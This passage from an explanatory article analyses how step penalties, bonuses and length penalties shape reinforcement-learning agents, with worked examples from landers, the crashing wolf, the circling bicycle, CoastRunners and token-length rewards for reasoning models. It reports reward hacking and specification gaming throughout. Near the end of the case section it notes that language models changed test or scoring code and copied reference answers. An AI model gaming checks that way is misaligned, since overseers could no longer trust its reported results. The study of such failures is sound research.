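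The pendulum's policy has only one adjustable number, so the plots show every possible policy of its kind. Hämäläinen and colleagues also studied a simulated humanoid controlled by a neural network with over 2 million adjustable numbers. They could plot only flat slices through the space of that network's policies, and a slice can miss a false solution that lies elsewhere. In the slices, early termination removed some false solutions, as it had for the pendulum. The researchers also note that if the penalty for effort is too large, a humanoid easily learns to lie on the ground, which is equivalent to letting the pendulum hang.

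Lange and colleagues avoided this problem on the real cart by adding an action penalty only after the agent could balance the pole. Each nonzero action added a penalty one thousandth the size of the normal step penalty. After 61 more episodes, the agent made visibly smaller movements. It also brought the pole under control slightly sooner, in 46 steps instead of 50, although the pole's largest deviation from upright rose from 1.9 to 2.3 degrees. They did only one run and had no comparison run without the action penalty, so the extra training could account for some of the change.

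## Experiments that change the penalty and measure behaviour

Theory suggests that a very small step penalty has no visible effect, a moderate one makes the agent finish the task in fewer steps, and a very large one makes it stop attempting the task or end the episode early. A direct test would be to train agents with many different sizes of the same penalty, keep everything else the same, and record both their behaviour and their scores. Scores alone aren't enough, because a larger penalty lowers the score even if the agent behaves as before.

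No published study appears to have changed the lander's engine penalties or crash penalty and measured the effect on behaviour, although some have adjusted other parts of the reward. For example, *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) tunes the weights for distance, leg contact, speed and tilt, but leaves the fuel penalty fixed because it treats fuel use as a physical property of the craft. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) splits the lander's reward into eight weighted features for a user study.

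The reward formula gives a rough idea of what a sweep would find. The table scales both engine penalties by the same factor and shows the return in three cases: a landing that uses as much fuel as the built-in pilot does, the fastest safe landing, and a free fall. It assumes no random push and no discounting.

| Main-engine penalty per frame | Landing with the built-in pilot's fuel use | Fastest safe landing | Free fall |
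| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 261 | 261 | −142 |
| 0.3 (standard) | 231 | 243 | −142 |
| 3 | −39 | 81 | −142 |
| 4.5 | −189 | −9 | −142 |
| 7.5 | −489 | −189 | −142 |

Free fall becomes better than the built-in pilot's landing once the penalty reaches about 4 points per frame, 13 times the standard, and better than the fastest safe landing at about 6.7 points. An agent that sometimes crashes would have reason to choose free fall at a lower penalty. Doubling or halving the standard penalty would leave it far below these levels, so either change should affect how efficiently a skilled agent lands, but not whether it lands.

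### Penalties too small to matter

In the two-partner lander built by Simmons and colleagues, the side engines run at 70% power because full thrust proved too strong for the small corrections the task needs. As a side effect, this lowers their penalty to 0.021 points per frame, so a frame of the main engine carries about 14 times the penalty of a frame of a side engine, up from 10 times.

This hardly changes the agent's incentives, because the penalty per unit of thrust stays the same. At 70% power, a correction has to last about 1.43 times as long, which offsets the lower penalty per frame (1.43 × 0.021 ≈ 0.03).

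Their experiment is more informative about how different pilots behave under one set of penalties. In an informal pilot study, 20 people new to the game each flew the lander alone for 10 episodes. Two groups of 45 agents then flew from the same starting conditions, one trained with human-like reaction delays and limits on perception and the other trained without them. The last row of the table is calculated from the row above it.

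| | People | Agents with delays | Agents without delays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side-engine presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Average length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Share of frames with the side engines off | 70% | 57% | 71% |
| Side-engine penalty per second | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

The agents without delays pressed the side engines more than six times as often as people did, yet incurred almost the same penalty. The penalty depends on total firing time, so it doesn't discourage rapid switching. To get smoother control, a designer would have to penalise each change of thrust.

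The penalties are also small. An agent that uses the side engines in this way loses 0.3 points per second, so it would take 33 seconds to lose as much as it does for a tilt of 0.1 radian, and an episode lasts only about ten seconds.

This only indirectly supports the idea that agents can largely ignore a very small penalty, because Simmons and colleagues didn't report agents trained without the penalty. MacGlashan and colleagues' analysis of the lander's reward terms also supports the idea, since the engine penalties seemed to have little influence on training.

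### Penalties that make agents selective

In *Timing is Everything*, Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022) studied tasks where every action carries a fixed penalty, however small the action. This is a particular problem when the agent chooses a force from a continuous range, because an ordinary policy almost never picks exactly zero and so incurs the penalty at nearly every step.

Their method, LICRA, splits the decision in two. One policy proposes an action, and a second policy sees the proposal and decides whether to carry it out or do nothing. With accurate value estimates, the second policy should act when

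reward for acting − action cost + γ·(value of the state after acting) ≥ reward for waiting + γ·(value of the state after waiting)

One of their test tasks shows why waiting can be worthwhile. An agent has to cross a 6 by 6 grid from one corner to the opposite one. It can move several cells in one action, and each move has a penalty of 1, while waiting has none. Near the start, a wind pushes the agent one cell diagonally at every step. The best policy is to wait for two steps while the wind carries the agent towards the goal, then cover the rest in a single jump, for a total penalty of 1.

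A driving experiment by Mguni and colleagues comes closest to the direct test described above. A simulated car travels along a single lane towards a goal and slows down unless it accelerates. Each acceleration a, between −1 and 1, has a penalty of K + a². The lane contains three zones where the car loses points for driving below a minimum speed, a different number in each. They raised K and counted how often the car drove too slowly in each zone, averaging over five training runs.

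As K rose, the LICRA agent gave priority to keeping up its speed in the zones with the largest losses. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the car needs four accelerations to stay above the minimum speed in each zone, and driving too slowly loses 2, 5 or 10 points there. If we ignore the a² part, the best policy depends on K as follows:

| Fixed penalty K | Zones where keeping up speed is worthwhile |
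| --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | All three |
| 0.5 to 1.25 | The two with larger losses |
| 1.25 to 2.5 | Only the one with the largest loss |
| Above 2.5 | None |

The experiment is good evidence for the middle range, because the researchers raised one penalty and recorded the behaviour. However, it used a small simulated task and a learning method designed for penalised actions, so an ordinary agent may be less selective.

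In a second driving task, on a highway with other cars and with the same form of penalty, ordinary agents did much worse than LICRA. PPO had a final average return of 0.24, compared with 2.63 for LICRA using PPO. SAC, another standard algorithm for continuous control, scored 0.37, compared with 1.75 for a version of LICRA that uses SAC to decide whether to act. Mguni and colleagues think one reason is that LICRA can easily choose zero acceleration, while the other methods incur a penalty at every step.

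The option to do nothing can't fully explain LICRA's advantage. In an investment task, both LICRA and an ordinary PPO agent could move a tenth of their risky assets into a safe one, move a tenth the other way, or do nothing. Each move had a penalty of 1. LICRA scored 26.40 on average, while PPO scored only 19.60. Separating the decision to act from the choice of action may itself help the agent learn.

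An energy penalty can affect how an agent moves as well as how often it acts. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained four-legged robots to move while using little mechanical energy, without programming a gait in advance. The real robots adopted different gaits at different speeds. On even ground, the gaits were regular and resembled those of horses and sheep. On rough ground they became irregular, which matches findings about how animals move.

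The same energy penalty can favour different gaits because the most efficient gait depends on speed. Suppose that at speed v, one gait uses 1 + 2v² units of energy per second and another uses 3 + v². The first is more efficient only below a speed of about 1.4. An energy penalty alone would favour standing still, so training must also reward the robot for moving at the chosen speed.

Fu and colleagues showed that penalising energy can produce energy-efficient gaits that nobody specified. Because the gaits changed with speed and terrain, the result is evidence of what an energy penalty can do, but not of which penalty sizes work.

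### Penalties that may stop the agent from trying

Mguni and colleagues also tested a lander with a fixed penalty of 5 points per action, nearly 17 times the standard penalty for firing the main engine for one frame. They changed the rest of the reward too, so that the lander earned 100 points for a soft landing on the pad and lost 100 for running out of fuel or losing contact with the pad while landing. The table gives average final returns over six training runs.

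| Learning method | Without LICRA | With LICRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 61.20 | 98.03 |
| PPO | 49.77 | 58.84 |

These returns are hard to interpret. With the standard physics, even the fastest safe landing requires firing the main engine for about 60 frames, which would lose 300 points at 5 points per frame, three times the reward for landing. The reported returns may leave out the fixed penalty, or each action may last for several frames.

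Mguni and colleagues repeated the test with penalties of 0, 10 and 20 points per action. At 10 and 20, PPO's returns declined during training and didn't settle, while LICRA with PPO settled at a high return. We would expect returns to decline if the agent gave up landing, but they could also decline if it kept trying to land and controlled the craft badly. The researchers reported the returns without recording engine use, so we can't tell which happened.

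The SAC version of LICRA also learned fastest and scored highest when the penalty was 0, so its advantage on the lander doesn't come only from using penalised actions more carefully.

In a related test, a simulated car had a small supply of fuel. Accelerating and braking used fuel in proportion to their strength, and running out led to a large negative reward. Most of the methods compared with LICRA failed to learn anything. Mguni and colleagues suggest that these agents ran out of fuel too easily while exploring, whereas LICRA could explore by doing nothing. CPO, a method designed to respect constraints, matched LICRA in some runs but was less reliable.

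Hämäläinen and colleagues' pendulum experiment is still the best-measured example of a penalty leading to inaction, but its one-number controller can't show how often penalties lead larger agents to do nothing.

The evidence that larger penalties lead agents to end episodes early is weaker. Neither the calculations for Russell and Norvig's grid nor the imitation-learning experiments measure how trained agents' behaviour changes as one penalty gradually increases.

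### Rewards for staying in the air

The opposite incentive is a positive reward at each step. Li and Maulik (2026) used one in *SALSA-RL* to train a lander to hover. They added a bonus of 0.2 points per step and removed the rewards for leg contact and landing. They also moved the target to about 1.3 units above the craft's resting position on the pad. The lander lost 300 points for crashing, leaving the screen or touching the ground. The fuel penalties stayed the same.

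The bonus exceeds the fuel penalty for hovering, which is about 0.17 points per frame, so a craft that stays perfectly level gains about 0.03 points per frame. Firing a side engine constantly at full power would cancel this gain.

The 300-point penalty for touching the ground influences the agent's behaviour far more than the bonus of 0.2 per step. At the γ of 0.99 that Li and Maulik used, the bonus affects the choice between policies as much as a 20-point penalty for ending the episode would. Even without the bonus, the agent would lose far fewer points on fuel by hovering for 1,000 frames than it would by crashing.

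Li and Maulik designed this lander to test a method for detecting unstable control, and they show four flights. Control became steadier over time in three of them, and in the other the craft crashed in the last frame shown. The experiment confirms that an agent can learn to hover when the reward favours it, but four flights are too few to tell how often it succeeds. Because several reward terms changed together, the flights also don't isolate the effect of the bonus or the larger crash penalty.

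Measuring the current state is expensive in some real tasks, such as chemistry experiments. Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023), in *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let their agents skip measurements and act on old information. In a lander task, the agent received the usual reward on steps when it took a measurement, and a bonus of 0.1 points in place of that reward on steps when it didn't.

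One study compared two methods, OSMBOA and DMSOA, over 20 training runs each. OSMBOA decides at every step whether to measure. DMSOA chooses an action and the number of steps to repeat it before measuring again.

| | OSMBOA | DMSOA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmeasured steps per measured step | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| Average episode length | longer | shorter |
| Successful landings | fewer | significantly more |
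| Return, including the bonus | slightly higher | slightly lower |

The method with the higher return was therefore worse at landing. Bellinger and colleagues attribute its higher return to the extra time it spent in the air.

The bonus of 0.1 doesn't fully explain this. The experiment cut episodes off at 400 steps. At OSMBOA's average rate, an episode of that length includes about 99 unmeasured steps, which earn only about 10 points in total. DMSOA skips measurements more often, so it would earn the same total from bonuses in about 163 steps.

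Leaving out the usual reward on unmeasured steps may also have mattered, because it breaks the cancellation that makes potential-based shaping safe. If the craft moves away from the pad on an unmeasured step, it receives 0.1 points instead of losing points, and it then gains points if it returns on a measured step. It also avoids the engine penalty whenever it fires an engine without measuring. An agent could therefore gain reward by moving back and forth, although Bellinger and colleagues didn't test whether theirs did.

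They also warn that if the bonus for skipping a measurement is too large relative to the usual reward, the agent may never measure and may fail at the task. If the bonus is too small, the agent may measure at every step. They report that the bonus needed fine-tuning on the lander, but they didn't test this warning there by varying it. In tasks with a simple, uniform reward, any bonus slightly above the usual reward worked.

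### Wrong weights and more capable agents

The effect of a badly sized penalty also depends on what the agent can learn. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine flawed reward functions across four environments and evaluated each agent using a separate "true" reward that represented what the designer wanted.

One flaw is misweighting, in which the training reward contains the right terms but gives them the wrong relative importance. For example, a traffic controller should reduce both commuting time and acceleration, since hard acceleration increases carbon emissions. If the penalty for acceleration is too small, the controller may save time by making cars accelerate too much.

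Suppose gentle driving takes 30 minutes and involves 10 units of acceleration, while aggressive driving takes 25 minutes and involves 20 units. The designer wants to penalise each minute and each unit of acceleration by 1 point, but mistakenly sets the acceleration penalty to 0.2.

| | Gentle driving | Aggressive driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | −40 | −45 |
| Training reward | −32 | −29 |

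The mistake does no harm while the agent can only drive gently. Once it can learn to drive aggressively, its training reward rises by 3 points and its true reward falls by 5. Any acceleration penalty above 0.5 would have prevented this, so the designer could have set the penalty almost 50% too low without changing the best behaviour.

Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards further, earning more training reward but less true reward. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed suddenly as its model grew, and its true reward dropped sharply. A test on a small agent can therefore miss a problem that appears in a larger one. The study used nine reward functions chosen for their flaws, only some of which were misweightings, so the results don't show how often a wrongly sized step penalty causes such a change.

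## Reported cases of unintended strategies

Researchers and hobbyists have published many accounts of agents that earned reward in ways nobody intended, and several involve per-step rewards or penalties. The strategies fall into three groups. Some agents end the episode early because every further step loses points. Others go in circles because they can collect the same bonus repeatedly. Others do nothing because acting carries a penalty or a risk and idling doesn't.

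### Ending the episode early

In 2021, a story about a simulated wolf that was supposed to catch sheep spread widely on the Chinese internet. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, gives the rewards as +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for running into a boulder and −0.1 for each second of delay. After 20,000 training iterations, the designers found that the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep. It had learned to run into a boulder, which killed it and stopped the time penalty.

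A failed chase loses more than the boulder does if it lasts over 10 seconds. Suppose a chase lasts t seconds and succeeds with probability p. Its expected return is 10p − 0.1t, while hitting a nearby boulder returns −1, so chasing is better only when

p > (0.1t − 1)/10

| Length of the chase | Chance of a catch above which chasing is better |
| --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 0% |
| 20 seconds | 10% |
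| 30 seconds | 20% |
| 60 seconds | 50% |
| 110 seconds | never better |

This adds a chance of failure to the earlier inequality for giving up. A more distant boulder makes chasing slightly more attractive, because the wolf also loses points on the way to the boulder. If the boulder is 5 seconds away, a 20-second chase needs only a 5% chance of success to be worthwhile.

A wolf that succeeds in 5% of its 20-second chases loses 1.5 points per chase on average, so it scores better by hitting a nearby boulder. If its success rate rose to 50%, the same rewards would favour hunting, which would gain it an average of 3 points per chase.

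ChinAI calls the wolf a misspecified system, but one of its designers, who goes by Sdust, mainly blamed too little training. The results improved with more iterations, and the wolf eventually learned to catch sheep. ChinAI mentions no change to the rewards. Longer training can work only if the wolf still chases sheep sometimes, for example through random exploration, and catches enough of them to raise its estimate of a chase's value.

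A larger boulder penalty would have been a more direct remedy. In a 60-second game, a penalty above 6 points would make crashing worse than even an unsuccessful chase.

A similar incentive may explain a failure in robotics. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target past two pillars that it couldn't sense. At each step, the arm lost points equal to its distance from the target in metres, plus a fixed 0.05. Reaching the target earned 5 points and ended the episode, which otherwise stopped after 100 steps. In preliminary runs, hitting a pillar also ended the episode, and an arm trained without a penalty for coming close to the pillars ended up with a collision rate of 100%.

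Hao calls this a failure to learn and doesn't test the cause. The arm may have learned to crash because ending the episode early avoided further per-step penalties. If the preliminary runs used the same values as the main experiment, including a collision penalty of 0.2, an arm that wandered 0.3 metres from the target for all 100 steps would lose about 22 points at γ = 0.99, while one that hit a pillar on its third step would lose about 1. A successful ten-step detour would return about +3, so crashing would not be the best policy, but it would be much better than wandering.

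Most of those 22 points come from the distance term, which is meant to guide the arm but also acts as a penalty on time. The constant step penalty contributes about 3 points, still far more than the collision penalty.

A simpler possible explanation for the collapse is that the arm just headed for the target. The straight line from the start to every target ran through at least one pillar, so such an arm would crash every time, with or without a step cost. Adding targets with a clear path could separate the two explanations, because an arm that had learned to end episodes early would still turn towards a pillar.

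Hao let the arm pass through the pillars, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside one, so that a collision no longer ended the episode. After training, the arm reached the target without a collision in 92.5% of trials, but it passed the pillars with less than a centimetre to spare. When Hao increased the pillars' radius from 3 to 5.5 centimetres without retraining the arm, its success rate fell to 9.5%.

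Hao attributes the narrow margin to the per-step penalty, which reduces the total reward for a wide detour. This is plausible, but every version of the reward in the main comparison included that penalty, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Raising the collision penalty to 10 points, 50 times its original value, kept the success rate with the widest pillars above 50% in only 2 of 10 training runs. A collision penalty is zero whether the arm clears the pillar by a millimetre or by 5 centimetres, so it gives little incentive to keep further away. A penalty for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar kept the success rate above 50% in all 30 runs, although it made the arm's path about 19% longer.

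### Going in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Randløv's Danish article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?", 1998) describes the balancing stage. The agent received a penalty only when it fell, and it fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

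In their first experiments with a goal, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The bicycle went in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They explained that the reward function rewarded circling and that a bicycle is physically very stable when ridden in circles of a certain size.

They were right to mention stability, because circling earns this kind of reward slowly. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer to a distant goal, loses nothing for moving away, and rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres. Each 188-metre lap takes it 60 metres closer and then 60 metres further away, so the lap earns 60 points. Riding the same distance straight towards the goal would earn 188. An agent that falls over when it tries to ride straight can't collect those points, but it can keep earning if it circles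 steadily. The difficulty of riding straight therefore helps keep the agent in the profitable loop described earlier.

A penalty of 1 point for each metre lost would reduce the reward for a lap to zero. A step penalty equivalent to between 0.32 and 1 point per metre ridden would also make circling unprofitable and leave the direct route worthwhile, because circling earns 0.32 points per metre and the direct route earns 1. However, it would give a struggling agent an incentive to fall over quickly unless the penalty for falling was large enough. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to its goal.

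A step penalty is less effective when an agent can earn more per step by repeating a loop of actions than by doing the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race.

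The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after it hit them. It circled there, timing each lap so the targets were back when it arrived. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

The post doesn't give point values, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a lap of the lagoon takes 100 steps and earns 30 points, and the boat can keep circling for 2,000 steps. Finishing the race takes 1,000 steps, earns 200 points from targets and ends the episode.

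| Step penalty | Circling for 2,000 steps | Finishing the race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 600 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −200 | −200 |
| 0.6 | −600 | −400 |

Finishing returns more than circling only when the penalty is above 0.4 points per step, and both returns are then negative. The boat would then finish mainly to stop the penalties. If it could also end the episode by sinking after 100 steps, sinking would return −60 at the highest penalty in the table, which is more than finishing or circling would return. A bonus of more than 400 points for finishing would make finishing better than circling without any step penalty.

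OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, asking people to evaluate the agent's play, and inferring a sensible goal from many similar games. The post doesn't report any tests of these methods on the boat.

Some designers guard against loops in advance. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent moves between street-level photographs and earns partial rewards as it approaches its destination. A place 150 metres away, for example, is worth half the reward for arriving. The agent can collect each place's reward only once, and only while it is getting closer, so it can't circle the destination collecting points. The paper notes that a longer route can still earn slightly more than a short one because it may pass more rewarded places.

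*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) uses positive step rewards to encourage speed. The agent can earn more per step by standing in the finish zone than by driving, and reaching the zone doesn't end the episode. Suppose driving earns 1 point per step, standing at the finish earns 2, and every episode lasts 1,000 steps. Arriving after 400 steps then returns 1,600 points and arriving after 600 returns 1,400, so the agent earns more by arriving sooner even though there is no penalty for time.

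Discounting weakens this incentive when the agent is far from the finish. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and the same illustrative rewards, arriving one step sooner is worth only about 0.05 points to an agent 300 steps away. The designers therefore added an exploration reward to guide the agent over long distances.

Early ending and looping can also occur together. In the Atari game Road Runner, researchers have repeatedly seen agents get themselves killed near the end of the first level so they can replay it and score more points.

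### Doing nothing

In 2013, the programmer Tom Murphy VII published a program that learned to play Nintendo games. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and left it paused. It couldn't lose while paused, and pausing carried no penalty. A per-step penalty that continued during the pause would have favoured resuming, but only if the expected penalty for waiting exceeded the penalty for losing.

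Murphy's program stopped for a reason other than a penalty on its actions. The experiments described earlier, such as the one in which a controller let its pendulum hang down to avoid the penalty on effort, are better evidence that such penalties can cause inaction. Published anecdotes about this seem to be rarer than stories about crashes and loops, but that may be weak evidence of how often it happens. An agent that stands still looks much like one that hasn't learned anything yet, and it is uninteresting to watch. A designer may lower the penalty and start again without telling anyone.

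### What case reports can't show

A well-documented case proves that a failure can happen with a particular reward and learning method, but it usually can't show how much each part of the reward contributed. Retraining the wolf without the time penalty, for the same number of iterations, would have tested the penalty's effect. The bicycle's stability and its one-sided reward both encouraged circling, and separating their effects would need a similar comparison.

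Details also change as people retell a case. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the bicycle as circling its goal at varying distances, but Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that it circled its starting point. This affects the explanation, because a bicycle circling a starting point far from the goal would earn reward for getting closer on half of every lap, whereas one that kept a constant distance from the goal would never earn that reward.

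Accounts of the boat also differ. In OpenAI's account, the targets were part of the game's ordinary scoring, and the mistake was to treat the score as a measure of racing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the boat's targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. In both accounts the reward failed to match its purpose, but only the 2020 account suggests that somebody added a reward to help the agent learn.

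It is harder to determine how often such failures happen. Krakovna and colleagues gathered about 60 examples from existing lists and from other researchers' contributions. People submit cases because something went wrong in an interesting way, so the collection doesn't count the projects in which a similar reward worked. The wolf case became famous partly because many Chinese readers saw their own burnout in it, so its fame doesn't show that it was typical.

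Successful penalties attract less attention, and lists of failures leave them out. *Emergent Collaborative and Competitive Behavior*, part of the documentation for the simulation library Abmarl, describes several agents that gather resources on a map. Each receives a small penalty for taking too long, and according to the documentation, this penalty encourages them to work together.

Collections can also miss failures. Booth, Knox and colleagues note that experts typically design detailed reward functions by trial and error. A designer who discards a bad reward function after brief testing has little reason to publish it. The number of published cases could therefore make step penalties seem more or less prone to failure than they are.

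The same case can appear in several collections, which makes the evidence look larger than it is. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the CoastRunners boat as an incident and cites OpenAI's post. Krakovna and colleagues cite the same post, so the two entries count as one observation.

Most of these cases involve small simulations. Reward hacking also occurs in highly capable language models, but in the cases that the evaluation organisation METR reported in 2025, the models exploited the grading rather than a per-step penalty. They changed the test or scoring code, or copied reference answers.

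## Penalties on tokens and tool calls in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode terminates when the model outputs an end marker. A correct answer earns the terminal reward. Some models can also call a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, partway through an answer.

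*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone is the same for a correct answer of 50 tokens as for one of 2,000. Similarly, the maze robot received +1 for getting out, however long it took. Each token takes time and computing power, so a length penalty usually reflects a real use of resources.

### A price for each token

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) uses the closest counterpart to a constant penalty per time step. It subtracts αL/L_max from the reward, where L is the answer's length, L_max is the maximum length and α sets the strength of the penalty. Each token therefore lowers the reward by α/L_max. With α = 0.2 and a limit of 8,000 tokens, a 4,000-token answer loses 0.1 points.

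If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, further reasoning is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the penalty for the extra tokens. At the rate above, the penalty for 6,000 extra tokens is 0.15 points.

| Question | Chance of success after 500 tokens | After 6,500 tokens | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 95% | 97% | Answer early |
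| Medium | 30% | 80% | Keep reasoning |
| Hard | 2% | 12% | Answer early |

On the easy question, the model stops early, as the designer intended. On the hard question, it gives up most of its chance of success because a quick wrong answer incurs a smaller penalty than a long attempt. The paper deliberately penalises wrong answers so that a model doesn't waste tokens on questions it can't solve, and it recommends keeping α small.

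### Where the comparison with step penalties fails

Most training programs subtract the length penalty once, from the score of the finished answer. Without discounting, the total is the same as it would be with a small penalty at each token, but the learning signal can differ. With per-token penalties, a token near the end is penalized only for what follows it. With a single deduction, common training methods give every token the same credit or blame, including the tokens that solved the problem.

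Many penalties also depend on the model's other answers. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question and computes each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages it:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A length penalty can compare each answer's length with the lengths of the other answers in the same group. A 2,000-token answer may then earn a bonus on one question and a penalty on another, whereas a fixed penalty per token would deduct the same amount from both.

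### Four ways to score length

**Position within the group.** Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describe the training of a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They place each answer on a scale between the shortest and longest in its group:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

A correct answer receives a length reward of λ. A wrong answer receives λ if λ is negative and 0 otherwise, so a short wrong answer earns no bonus. Training multiplies this length reward by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness.

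| Length | Correct? | λ | Length reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | no | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3,000 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 4,000 | no | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 5,000 | yes | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If the five answers ranged only from 1,000 to 1,100 tokens, the longest would still lose 0.5 points. The pressure to be brief therefore doesn't ease as answers get shorter, unless they are all the same length. Kimi Team and colleagues began training without the length reward and added it later.

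**Short correct answers.** Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, apply the penalty only to correct answers. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

1 − α·σ((length − mean)/standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the correct answers to the same question. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.2 and three correct answers have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. Their standard deviation is 816, and their rewards are 0.955, 0.9 and 0.845. A correct answer of any length gets a reward above 0.8, so it always scores higher than a wrong one.

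On that harder question, answers of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens would earn the same three rewards, so the penalty per token is a tenth as large.

**A charge near the limit.** *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. It sets a limit of 20,480 tokens and penalises only the last 4,096 of them:

penalty = (length − 16,384)/4,096, for lengths between 16,384 and 20,480

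A correct answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through this zone, so it loses 0.5 and receives a total reward of 0.5. An answer of 16,000 tokens loses nothing, and one that goes over the limit loses a full point. This penalty does not encourage the model to shorten ordinary answers, and *DAPO* uses it mainly to stabilise training. Many systems had treated any answer that hit the limit as a failure, which penalises sound reasoning for being long.

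**A requested length.** Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in the prompt and reward the model with

1 if correct (0 if wrong) − α·|target − length|

They used α = 0.0003. With a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,200 tokens scores 0.94 and one of 3,000 scores 0.4. A correct answer of 400 tokens scores 0.82 because it is too short. Each token up to the target adds 0.0003 to the reward, like an alive bonus, and each token beyond it subtracts the same amount.

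The second version treats the target as a maximum. A wrong answer receives a reward of 0, and a correct one receives α·(target − length) + 0.5, kept between 0 and 1. With the same α and target, the reward for a correct answer is 0.68 at 400 tokens, 0.5 at 1,000 and 0.2 at 2,000. Beyond about 2,667 tokens, it is 0, the same as for a wrong answer.

### Tokens saved and accuracy lost

Arora and Zanette trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with α at 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Larger penalties gave shorter answers and lower accuracy. The table compares two of the 7-billion-parameter models with the original on the MATH test and on AIME, a harder mathematics competition.

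| Test | α | Average tokens | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 0.1 | about 4,000 → 2,800 | −1% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.2 | about 14,000 → 9,000 | −2% |

The penalty produced only part of this saving, because reinforcement learning without it (α = 0) also shortened the answers. Compared with α = 0, training with α = 0.2 used 22% fewer tokens on AIME and 77% fewer on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. If the AIME figures all refer to the same model, training without a penalty would account for roughly half of the total reduction, bringing the average down to about 11,500 tokens.

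The model therefore made its largest cuts on easy problems, as intended. The 2% accuracy loss on AIME is too small to interpret with confidence, since it amounts to only six of 300 attempts (ten on each of 30 questions). Accuracy fell further at α = 0.4. Arora and Zanette think this happened because the answers got shorter too quickly for the model to adapt.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the designer's choice of α. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of length. In the example above, the shortest answer's reward is 0.055 above the mean and the standard deviation is 0.045, so its advantage is 1.22. Reducing α tenfold, to 0.02, makes both numbers a tenth as large, so the advantage is still 1.22. When Arora and Zanette used this normalisation, length and accuracy both fell sharply, so they left it out of their main experiments.

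*DAPO* reports that handling long answers better improved accuracy. Its baseline scored 30 on AIME. Ignoring answers that hit the length limit raised the score to 36, and another change raised it to 38. Adding the penalty near the limit then raised it to 41. This last gain is about one question out of 30, and because the changes were added one after another, the penalty might have a different effect by itself.

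Aggarwal and Welleck's exact-length model scored about 1% below a model trained from the same base without length control, with most of the gap on AIME. The maximum-length version matched that model. The average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics but missed it by 20–40% on unfamiliar subjects. Because these figures are based on averages, answers that are too long and too short can cancel out, and individual answers may miss the target by more.

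A uniform penalty seems to do more harm on hard problems. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits an answer into reasoning steps and compares ways of penalising them. A fixed penalty for each step severely reduced accuracy on AIME. Spreading a total penalty evenly over the steps averaged 53.4% accuracy with 4,676 tokens. The paper's method, which distributes the penalty unevenly, reached the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens.

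In experiments with the Qwen3 models, *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length mainly affected accuracy on questions that a model got right more than 25% and at most 75% of the time. For these questions, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers and dropped when answers were much shorter or much longer. A model has little accuracy to lose on questions it nearly always fails, so accuracy is most at risk on questions it can solve only with enough reasoning.

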